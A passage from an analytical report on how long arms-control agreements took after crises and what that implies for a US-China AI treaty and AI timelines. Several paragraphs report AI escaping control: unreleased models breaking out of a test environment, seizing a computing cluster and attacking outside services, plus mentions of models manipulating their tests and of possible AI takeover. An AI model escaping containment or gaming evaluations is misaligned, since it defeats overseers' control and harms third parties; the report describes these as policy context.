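| Removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons | Sarin attack near Damascus, August 2013 | 24 days | 13 days |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Decision to negotiate, February 2007 | 15 months | 26 months |

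Counting only the time after the crisis makes these agreements look faster than they were, because it leaves out the work people had done beforehand.

### What was ready beforehand

The hotline was a teleprinter link that let American and Soviet leaders exchange messages in an emergency. Both governments had proposed something like it before the missile crisis, the United States in April 1962 and the Soviet Union in July, according to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*. But each had included it in a plan for general disarmament, and the Soviet government would not separate it from the rest. In October the two countries came close to nuclear war while their leaders' messages took hours to arrive. In December the United States proposed the link as a separate measure, and the two governments signed an agreement six months later. So the main effect of the crisis was to separate a small, useful measure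 from a large, stalled package.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty bans nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators finished it in only ten days in Moscow (Kimball and Boese, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, 2003), but their governments had been discussing a test ban since October 1958. Richards and Zavales, in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), describe the final text as virtually identical to a draft put forward in Moscow, which drew on a Western proposal of August 1962.

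It is hard to say how much the missile crisis contributed to the treaty. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, kept rejecting a partial ban until the late spring of 1963. By then he was quarrelling with China, and the chief American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought he wanted a treaty that would isolate China. An earlier shock also did much to start the campaign for a ban. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. The treaty came more than nine years after that test.

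After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing for two days, and a Swedish power station raised the alarm when it detected the radiation. That September, states adopted two conventions at the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across its borders, and the other sets out how countries request and provide help. The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the same two subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and governments had been content with those until Chernobyl. With the guidelines to work from, government experts drafted both conventions in about four weeks.

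The sarin attack of August 2013 killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Under pressure from Russia, its main ally, Syria agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its weapons. American and Russian diplomats settled the plan in mid-September, and on 27 September the OPCW and the UN Security Council made it binding. Inspectors reached Damascus within days. They already had a treaty with detailed rules and an organisation that states had spent four years setting up. American engineers had begun building a transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents earlier that year, and later ran it on a ship in the Mediterranean. The last declared chemicals left Syria in June 2014, ten months after the attack.

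The Oslo Process on cluster munitions succeeded more because of its rules than because of fear. Israel's heavy use of these weapons in Lebanon in 2006 had caused an outcry, but no leader felt personally threatened by them. Norway and like-minded governments worked outside the usual forum and met their two-year deadline. They were helped by the model of the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines, which many of the same governments and campaigners had also negotiated outside the usual forum, in little more than a year.

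### Test-ban research, 1958 to 1996

Work on detecting underground nuclear tests is the clearest case of research that started long before the treaty it served. A bomb that explodes in the air scatters radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but one that explodes deep underground may produce nothing detectable except a tremor much like a small earthquake. Policing a ban on all tests therefore required a way to tell underground explosions from earthquakes.

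In July 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out whether this was possible. They had little data, since there had been only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test in Nevada the year before. The only accepted method for telling an explosion from an earthquake used the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so every distant station should record an upward jolt, whereas an earthquake should produce a downward jolt at some of them.

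The number of stations needed depended on how small a test the system was meant to detect. Soviet scientists proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two young American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion or larger. The British suggested 160 to 170 posts, which they thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons (about a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb) or larger. After seven weeks the conference recommended a system based on the British plan, but it did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor.

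The technical agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 American officials told the Soviet delegation that, based on data from new tests in Nevada, the system would work reliably only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales write that the true number was approximately zero. According to Burr and Montford, nobody found the error for several years because the American work was so secret.

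Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, raised another worry when he calculated that a country could weaken a bomb's seismic signal up to 300-fold by exploding it in a huge underground cavity. Soviet delegates asked why a government that was serious about a treaty would spend money on ways of evading it.

An American panel under Lloyd Berkner recommended in March 1959 that the government pay for much more seismic research. Until then, national support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year. The resulting programme, Vela, began that September, and the government had spent $202 million on its seismic work by 1970, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Part of the money paid for standard instruments at about 125 stations around the world. *Seismograph Diplomacy* notes that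 the Americans told the host countries the network was for basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose.

Vela produced useful results within three years. By mid-1962 better records had lowered the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. Partly for this reason, the United States reduced its demand from about 20 inspections a year on Soviet soil to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev offered 2 or 3, but he would no longer accept any by the time Harriman reached Moscow.

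A method for telling most earthquakes from explosions arrived just too late. In 1963 seismologists reported that, when regional waves were the same size, most earthquakes they had studied produced surface waves 5 to 10 times larger than the largest from explosions. Surface waves spread along the ground, and the method compares them with waves that travel through the earth's interior. By the late 1960s it worked well enough to meet the standard the United States had wanted in 1963.

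Better seismology in 1963 would have removed the strongest public argument against a full test ban, though probably not the military's reasons for opposing one. For much of 1962 the Soviet Union maintained that each country's own instruments could police a complete ban, and if Vela had started in 1954, after the fishing boat incident, American scientists might have been able to agree. But seismology became good enough a few years later, and a comprehensive treaty still took nearly thirty more years. The history mostly supports van der Vink and Paine's argument in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the main obstacle to further limits was that several American administrations wanted to go on developing new weapons, which meant testing them.

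Scientists used the long wait well. After a Geneva meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, decided that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate, and in 1976 the disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Console (2025) describes its work from the inside in *The GSE Story*. In 1984 the members ran a worldwide trial in which stations sent short summaries of their readings, mainly over the weather services' communication links. A second trial in 1991 added full recordings. The third began in January 1995 and involved over 50 countries and a prototype data centre in Virginia.

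When formal negotiations on a comprehensive treaty opened in January 1994, negotiators could draw on eighteen years of this work. The treaty's permanent monitoring system grew out of the third trial, and the prototype centre passed its software to Vienna. The treaty is still not in force, but NORSAR's *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* says its monitoring system is operating with over 300 stations. NORSAR runs a seismic array in Norway that the United States originally paid for. According to PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, researchers later compared the array's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that it had detected every test.

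Research also helped with an older treaty. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate had not approved the treaty, and some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately. The hot rock beneath the Nevada test site weakens seismic waves more than the rock beneath the Soviet sites, so a formula based on Nevada tests made explosions elsewhere look too big. When American scientists applied the formula to a US test in Alaska, it gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton explosion.

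In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans wanted to use Corrtex, which measures how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb, and the Soviets preferred seismic readings. They agreed in December 1987 to allow both, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the approval to the confidence that the scientists built up. Van der Vink and Paine attribute the long delay more to disputes inside the American government over whether to limit testing at all. Even if they are right, the experiment made it harder for opponents to use measurement as a reason for delay.

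The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental charity, acted before the governments did. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three monitoring stations around each country's main test site. The council's scientists had instruments running by late summer, according to its *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (Amodo, 2026) cites Vela and the Joint Verification Experiment as models for AI, though Amodo builds verification hardware and has an interest in the comparison.

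### What the fast agreements left out

The 1963 treaty was quick because it left out the hardest part, a ban on underground tests. Without that ban, the parties did not need the on-site inspections that worried the Soviet government, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs partly by promising a vigorous underground programme, and the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere after 1963, China until 1980.

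The treaty may also have delayed a full ban. Kimball and Boese argue that it ended the most visible and hated part of the arms race, and so reduced public pressure for anything more. The first ozone agreement was followed by stricter ones, but CFC makers had substitutes to sell, which gave them a reason to want stricter rules that the weapons laboratories lacked.

The Limited Test Ban Treaty was still worth having. Burr and Montford call it a significant public health success and cite a tentative official estimate that fallout from nuclear tests in the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

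The Chernobyl conventions deal with what governments do after an accident and contain no rules on how to build or run a reactor. States agreed on a convention about reactor safety only in 1994, eight years after Chernobyl. It relies on countries reviewing each other's reports and has no inspectors.

Inspectors in Syria could remove only the chemicals they knew about. They dealt with about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, an achievement in the middle of a civil war. But the OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration, and international investigators concluded that the government used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. A slower process might not have done better, because the government was hiding things from the inspectors.

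Countries outside the convention still use cluster munitions, and both Russia and Ukraine have fired them in their war. Wan and colleagues believe the treaty has nonetheless made using them more damaging to a country's reputation. The hotline had no comparable gaps, mainly because it did not restrict anything.

### Crises that produced no agreement

Some crises have made agreement harder. By the spring of 1960 the test-ban negotiators had settled the outline of a treaty that would ban everything except small underground tests. Their leaders were due to meet in Paris in May to decide how many inspections to allow and how long to refrain from the small tests as well. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and any chance of a deal in Paris disappeared. The following year, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing after a pause of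 nearly three years.

The missile crisis also set the two governments against each other, but it left both leaders afraid of nuclear war, whereas the U-2 incident mostly left each side with a grievance.

Other shocks frightened people without changing the positions of key governments. Hiroshima was probably the greatest shock in the history of arms control, and the talks that followed it failed. By 2001, negotiators had worked for more than six years on inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention and had a full draft, which the United States rejected that July. In the autumn, anthrax spores mailed to American journalists and politicians killed five people. The United States did not reconsider, and the treaty's review conference suspended its work in December without agreement.

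After the Fukushima reactor meltdowns in 2011, Switzerland proposed strengthening the reactor safety convention. Countries with large nuclear industries objected, and in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and postponed the details of how countries would share pathogen samples and the resulting vaccines.

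### Two readings of the record

As with the nuclear agreements, preparation saved time after a crisis only once the necessary governments wanted a deal. In all five fast cases, negotiators had earlier drafts, guidelines, a working inspectorate or a recent treaty to copy. This fits one reading, that a shock gives governments the will to act and preparation determines how fast they can do so. But it is weak evidence, because almost every serious proposal has an earlier draft. The failures are a better test, and several were just as well prepared. Negotiators already had a complete text when the anthrax letters came, and only two main questions were left when the U-2 incident happened.

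The five cases better support the other reading, that quick agreements are narrow and so provide little evidence about a demanding AI agreement. None of them let foreign inspectors into a great power's most valued programme. Syria came closest to a demanding disarmament agreement, but it was a weak state facing air strikes, and its ally was pressing it to accept. Nobody could put the United States or China in that position.

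The second reading can be taken too far, because a shock may also change minds slowly. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that Chernobyl had opened his eyes to what nuclear weapons could do. In December 1987, twenty months after the accident, he signed the INF Treaty, a demanding agreement between rivals that allowed American inspectors into Soviet missile bases. The accident was only part of the reason, since he had wanted arms cuts before Chernobyl and had economic motives too. The two sides had also been negotiating over the missiles it covered since the start of the decade.

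This suggests that a frightening AI incident could lead to a hotline or a duty to report accidents within months. A limit on training new models would probably take years, unless people had already tested ways to verify compliance. The limit could take even longer if the US and China blamed each other for the incident.

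## How fast is AI governance moving, and do the precedents apply to it?

AI governance now has its own record of lead times. National testing institutes and a California law took one to two years to start working. The European Union's AI Act will have taken more than seven years from its proposal until its last main duties take effect. The first binding international treaty on AI has not yet entered into force.

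### Measured lead times

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Entry into force, August 2024 | 3.3 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for general-purpose models, August 2025 | 4.3 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, December 2027 | 6.6 |
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products, August 2028 | 7.3 |
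| Council of Europe convention | Start of negotiations, April 2022 | Adoption of the text, May 2024 | 2.1 |
| Council of Europe convention | Start of negotiations, April 2022 | Entry into force, April 2027 at the earliest | at least 5 |
| UN scientific panel | Decision in principle, September 2024 | Appointment of members, February 2026 | 1.4 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Decision in principle, September 2024 | First meeting, July 2026 | 1.8 |
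| UK safety institute | Announcement of its forerunner, April 2023 | First published model tests, May 2024 | 1.1 |
| US safety institute | Announcement, November 2023 | First published model test, November 2024 | 1.0 |
| California's frontier AI law | First bill, February 2024 | Replacement law in force, January 2026 | 1.9 |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft concentrated on "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Legislators had to add rules for those models partway through the legislative process. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have started in stages since then, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains.

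The high-risk duties were central to the original proposal, and most were due in August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Commission proposed an amending law in November 2025. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), six days before the deadline it postponed. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. Companies had also lobbied for more time, which may have contributed to the delay. The chemical weapons inspectorate faced a similar choice in 1997 but started work with many of its rules unfinished.

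The same amendment included a much faster measure, a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the starting date as 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the amending law.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, adopted its AI convention on 17 May 2024. Irish Tech News lists the negotiators as those 46 states, the EU and eleven others, including the United States and Japan. The talks took two years, which is quick for 58 negotiators. The text was also undemanding, since it leaves out national defence and gives each party a good deal of freedom over how to apply it to private companies.

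Ratification has been slower. The entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the first signatures on 5 September 2024. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and in mid-2026 the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories but no other ratification. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Under Council of Europe rules, it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait ends. Even if the other four ratifications had all arrived in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

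UN member states agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. The General Assembly settled the terms in August 2025 and appointed the panel's forty members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The dialogue first met in July 2026. The panel assesses evidence and has no power to make rules.

The safety institutes were faster because each needed only its own government to act. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November and published tests of five models the following May. The United States announced its institute in November 2023 and published a joint test with Britain a year later. They are now called the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both began with voluntary access to companies' models. IFP, a think tank in Washington,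 recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year so that it can advise senior officials directly.

California's law took two attempts. A bill introduced in February 2024 would have let the state sue AI developers over catastrophic harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A milder bill followed in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The veto delayed the law by about a year, and the final version dropped some of the first bill's content.

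Most of the fast measures gather or publish information, and most needed only one government's consent. None limits how capable a model a company may train. They are good evidence that some AI governance can work within two years, but weak evidence about how long the United States and China would need to agree on such a limit.

### Talks between the United States and China

The US and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that China treated the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the Americans treated them as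 a specialised channel for managing risk.

That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Renshaw and Hunnicutt quote the White House statement in *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms*. Neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the agreement.

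No further official dialogue followed for more than two years. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) calls this gap remarkable given how fast AI was developing. MacCarthy and Schonander place the turning point in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic shared Mythos with selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could repair their systems. In May, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to start a new dialogue.

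Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported plans for the first official talks devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, according to China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Afterwards both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews staff, presents their statements side by side. The two are nearly identical, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The White House also promised the next exchange "by November", while China promised it "in November". Berkowitz (2026) also reported the White House's timing in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"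 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, but ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. They agreed on a channel four months after agreeing to talk, which is fast even compared with the US-Soviet hotline, which took eight months after the missile crisis. But the September statements only committed the two governments to establish a channel, whereas the hotline agreement specified the equipment and the route of the cables.

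On 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), relies only on Bessent's remarks. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement covers far more than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but without details it would be hard to hold either government to it.

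People who want these talks to succeed disagree about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define "red lines" for matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think both are asking too much. They want technical experts to meet regularly to discuss how to test models and reduce risks, without bargaining or aiming for a binding treaty.

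Their best argument is that the two governments have little trust to build on, and that each can adopt good safety practices for its own reasons. Doing so would probably be quick, but it would do little about a race, because a country willing to slow down only if its rival does needs some form of bargain. Expert exchanges could prepare for one. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions, leaders' support yields "a channel rather than a process".

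### Has a risk awareness moment arrived?

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most advanced models, signed a letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Automated AI development means using AI to do AI research, which could make progress much faster. The letter rests on three claims: that companies are close to fully automating this research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that having the option to pace it is a good response.

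IFP found evidence for the first claim, though how much automation would speed up progress remains uncertain. The other two claims rest more on qualitative argument. The letter was vague enough to cover many different policies. Signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, a much smaller request than a slowdown now.

Events that summer made the letter harder to dismiss. In July, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute later reported similar but smaller incidents. In September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, according to *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026). Fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for that month's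 summit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

This looks something like Guest's "risk awareness moment", after which drastic measures become politically possible. If that moment came in September 2026, Guest's central estimate of four years to signature would give a date of about September 2030, and his 90% interval of two to eight years would run from 2028 to 2034.

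Those dates apply only if the United States and China negotiate seriously. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after such a moment. If they do, there is a 50% chance of signature by September 2030, which makes the overall chance 20%. If there is only a 30% chance that such a moment has already come, the overall chance falls to 6%, plus something for the chance that one comes later and the talks go unusually fast. If the moment came in September 2028 instead, the central date would move to 2032 and the interval to 2030–2036.

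There are good reasons to doubt that the count has begun. Guest's test concerns people who can make drastic policy, which employees of AI companies cannot do. So far the governments have talked, planned an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, agreed that people should stay involved in major military decisions. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. The US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the two presidents met. These actions suggest that the US administration is not ready to restrain its own companies, although the Cold War showed that governments can compete and negotiate at the same time.

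China's position is harder to judge. Xiao, who works at a leading Chinese university, cites the growing number of incidents as a reason for talks, but one scholar's concern is weak evidence of what Xi would accept. The evidence that the lead-time count has started comes mostly from American companies and commentary.

On the other hand, Guest allowed that concern could build slowly, and such a moment might be visible only afterwards. The summer's incidents also had a political advantage over the U-2 affair of 1960, because they happened inside American companies and neither government could blame the other. Mythos was more divisive, because it left China exposed to a tool it could not examine.

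### Do the old treaties resemble an AI agreement?

The chemical weapons ban is probably the closest precedent for a demanding AI agreement. It restrained rivals, covered materials that have ordinary commercial uses, and sent inspectors into private plants. It took about seven and a half years after the superpowers had agreed on the principle. AI differs from chemical weapons in several ways, some of which suggest an agreement would be faster and others that it would be slower.

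One of the strongest objections to the analogy is that AI is dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argued in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that dual use alone does not prevent arms control. The difficulty, they argued, depends on how easily inspectors can tell military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to see a great deal if the uses look alike, and letting them see it gives away commercial and military secrets if the technology is everywhere. They expected cooperation to be hardest where both problems occur together. AI seems to have both, since people can use the same chips and models to write advertising copy or to search for weaknesses in an enemy's software.

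Defenders of an AI treaty can answer that it need not separate civilian from military uses. If the danger comes from building a system that nobody can control, a limit on capabilities would apply to civilian and military developers alike, and inspectors would have less need to tell them apart. But the parties would have to give up more, because such a limit would delay medicines and profits as well as weapons. The chemical weapons ban required no comparable sacrifice from industry, because companies could keep making nearly all their products.

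Software is also harder to monitor than plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, because anyone with a copy of a model can make another without using up the first. MacCarthy and Schonander note that nearly all of China's models are open source, so users can download and change them without the developer's knowledge. An agreement could not recall those models, but it could restrict the training of more powerful ones, which takes many specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.

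The analogy is strongest here. Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of checking compliance with an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear arms control had handled. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that print them, and Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". The United States and its allies therefore have some power over who can build the largest data centres.

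Past experience is a reason to be cautious about relying on that power. The Baruch Plan relied on control of uranium, which turned out to be plentiful, and many American officials badly overestimated how long the Soviet bomb would take. Bessent also said China had ordered few of the chips it was allowed to buy, because it was trying to build its own. Reaching a given level of ability also tends to take less computing as methods improve, which weakens any limit based on chips.

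The speed of AI progress makes long negotiations risky. IFP reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow more than a hundredfold during a four-year negotiation, and a threshold could be out of date before anyone signed the agreement. The activities people want to control have also changed. In 2023 Guest had in mind limits on large training runs, while the 2026 letter is about automated research inside companies, much of which happens between training runs. The AI Act had the same problem when general-purpose models arrived midway through the legislative process.

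A treaty can be designed to change, as the Montreal Protocol was. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what will slow or pause when they appear. The signs could include a sharp rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or growing attempts by models to manipulate their tests. The governments would then not have to negotiate a permanent speed limit, which would probably take longer. But someone would have to decide whether a warning sign had appeared. The scientists who designed a test-ban monitoring system in 1958 left a similar question open, and governments argued about inspections for years.

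Rivalry is the objection that applies most directly to the United States and China. Salib and Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. The failure of the Baruch Plan supports the first claim, as does the fact that the superpowers agreed on the Partial Test Ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after both had large arsenals. The trade threat is riskier, because it might persuade China to negotiate or might convince Chinese leaders that the talks were another way to hold their country back.

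Defenders of a deal reply that a race could be worse for both countries. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. Wagman adds that restraint makes sense only for a country reasonably confident that the other is also restrained. Because perfect verification is impossible, Wagman aims to make cheating likely enough to be discovered, and bad enough for the cheater, that keeping the agreement is the better choice. This fairly describes how the nuclear and chemical treaties work when they succeed. It also means that the two countries would still need inspections even if both feared losing control.

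Wagman's own field has a precedent outside arms control. In 1989 the G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force to fight money laundering, and it issued forty recommendations within a year. The recommendations needed no ratification because they are not a treaty. Governments review each other's performance and publicly list countries that fall short, which makes banks wary of those countries. However, this method works best on countries that depend on the international banking system, and it would be hard to use against either of the two largest economies.

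Private companies, rather than governments, build the most advanced AI, but that need not slow a treaty down. American CFC companies accepted international controls a year before governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The AI company leaders who called for a slowdown in September 2026 could play a similar role. Wagman says it is fair to ask whether such calls also serve the companies' competitive interests, but the CFC companies had commercial motives too, and the treaty still worked. A more serious difference is that CFC makers could sell substitutes, while an AI company that stops at a limit has nothing equivalent to offer its investors, except perhaps more sales of its existing models.

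The small number of leading developers should help, because a first limit on frontier AI could begin with two governments and a handful of companies, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43 ratifications to enter into force. Some of the necessary institutions also exist. National institutes already test advanced models, while the IAEA had to build its inspectorate from nothing. An international network has linked these institutes since November 2024, though China was not among its founding members.

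AI could help to draft an agreement, find compromises and work through technical details. Guest expected a modest gain from this, and the record of the Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests the same, since work on the final text took up so little of the time. AI might have saved more time on the chemical weapons ban, where negotiators spent years sorting chemicals and designing inspections, but it could not have made either superpower want the ban sooner.

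## How much of the payoff depends on slow AI progress?

Past lead times range from about a year for a national testing institute to twenty years or more for the chemical weapons ban. Whether a given lead time is too long depends on when transformative AI arrives, which nobody knows. A funder therefore has to estimate both when a treaty or institution would be in place and when transformative AI will arrive, and simple arithmetic helps in comparing the two dates.

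Toby Ord's Forethought essay on timelines gives the example of a book, which takes about five years to have a real effect, counting planning, the contract, writing, publisher's delays and a year or more for the ideas to spread. Ord thinks there is about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now believes he gave that argument too much weight.

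Most of the treaties took longer than five years, and some prominent forecasts of AI timelines have become much shorter since Ord wrote. Both are reasons to lower the 80% figure.

### When forecasters expect transformative AI

Ord's median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He thinks everyone should have a wide distribution, because well-informed experts disagree and none of them has good grounds for dismissing the others' views.

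Many of these experts are also very unsure of their own forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project is known for expecting AI soon. Ord quotes his forecast of when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its median was 2030, but its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival by the end of the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term and 37% for later. On those figures, a treaty that started working in January 2033, when the next term ends, had a 37% chance of being early enough.

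The group's November forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), gives a much earlier date for a "superhuman AI researcher". This milestone is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of this before 2029. All of them now think it will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress substantially. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

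Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues translate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. METR's estimate is uncertain, as it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why their model had failed. After such a large error, the model's forecasts for the coming year deserve limited trust, but the error was an underestimate of the speed-up.

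Other people have also come to expect faster progress. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. It also covers many sceptics, but the recent record doesn't favour them. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

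That is a reason to put less weight on long median timelines. It does not establish when AI will change civilisation, because an AI can beat a forecast on a mathematics test without being close to having that effect. A funder should probably take both Ord's broad timeline and something like the November forecast seriously.

### The chance that a treaty comes in time

Let *L* be the lead time of a treaty and *T* the time until transformative AI, both counted from now, the end of 2026. Suppose that each follows a lognormal distribution, which cannot fall below zero and has a long tail of late dates. If the two are independent, the chance that the treaty comes first is

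P(*L* < *T*) = Φ((ln median *T* − ln median *L*) / √(σL² + σT²)).

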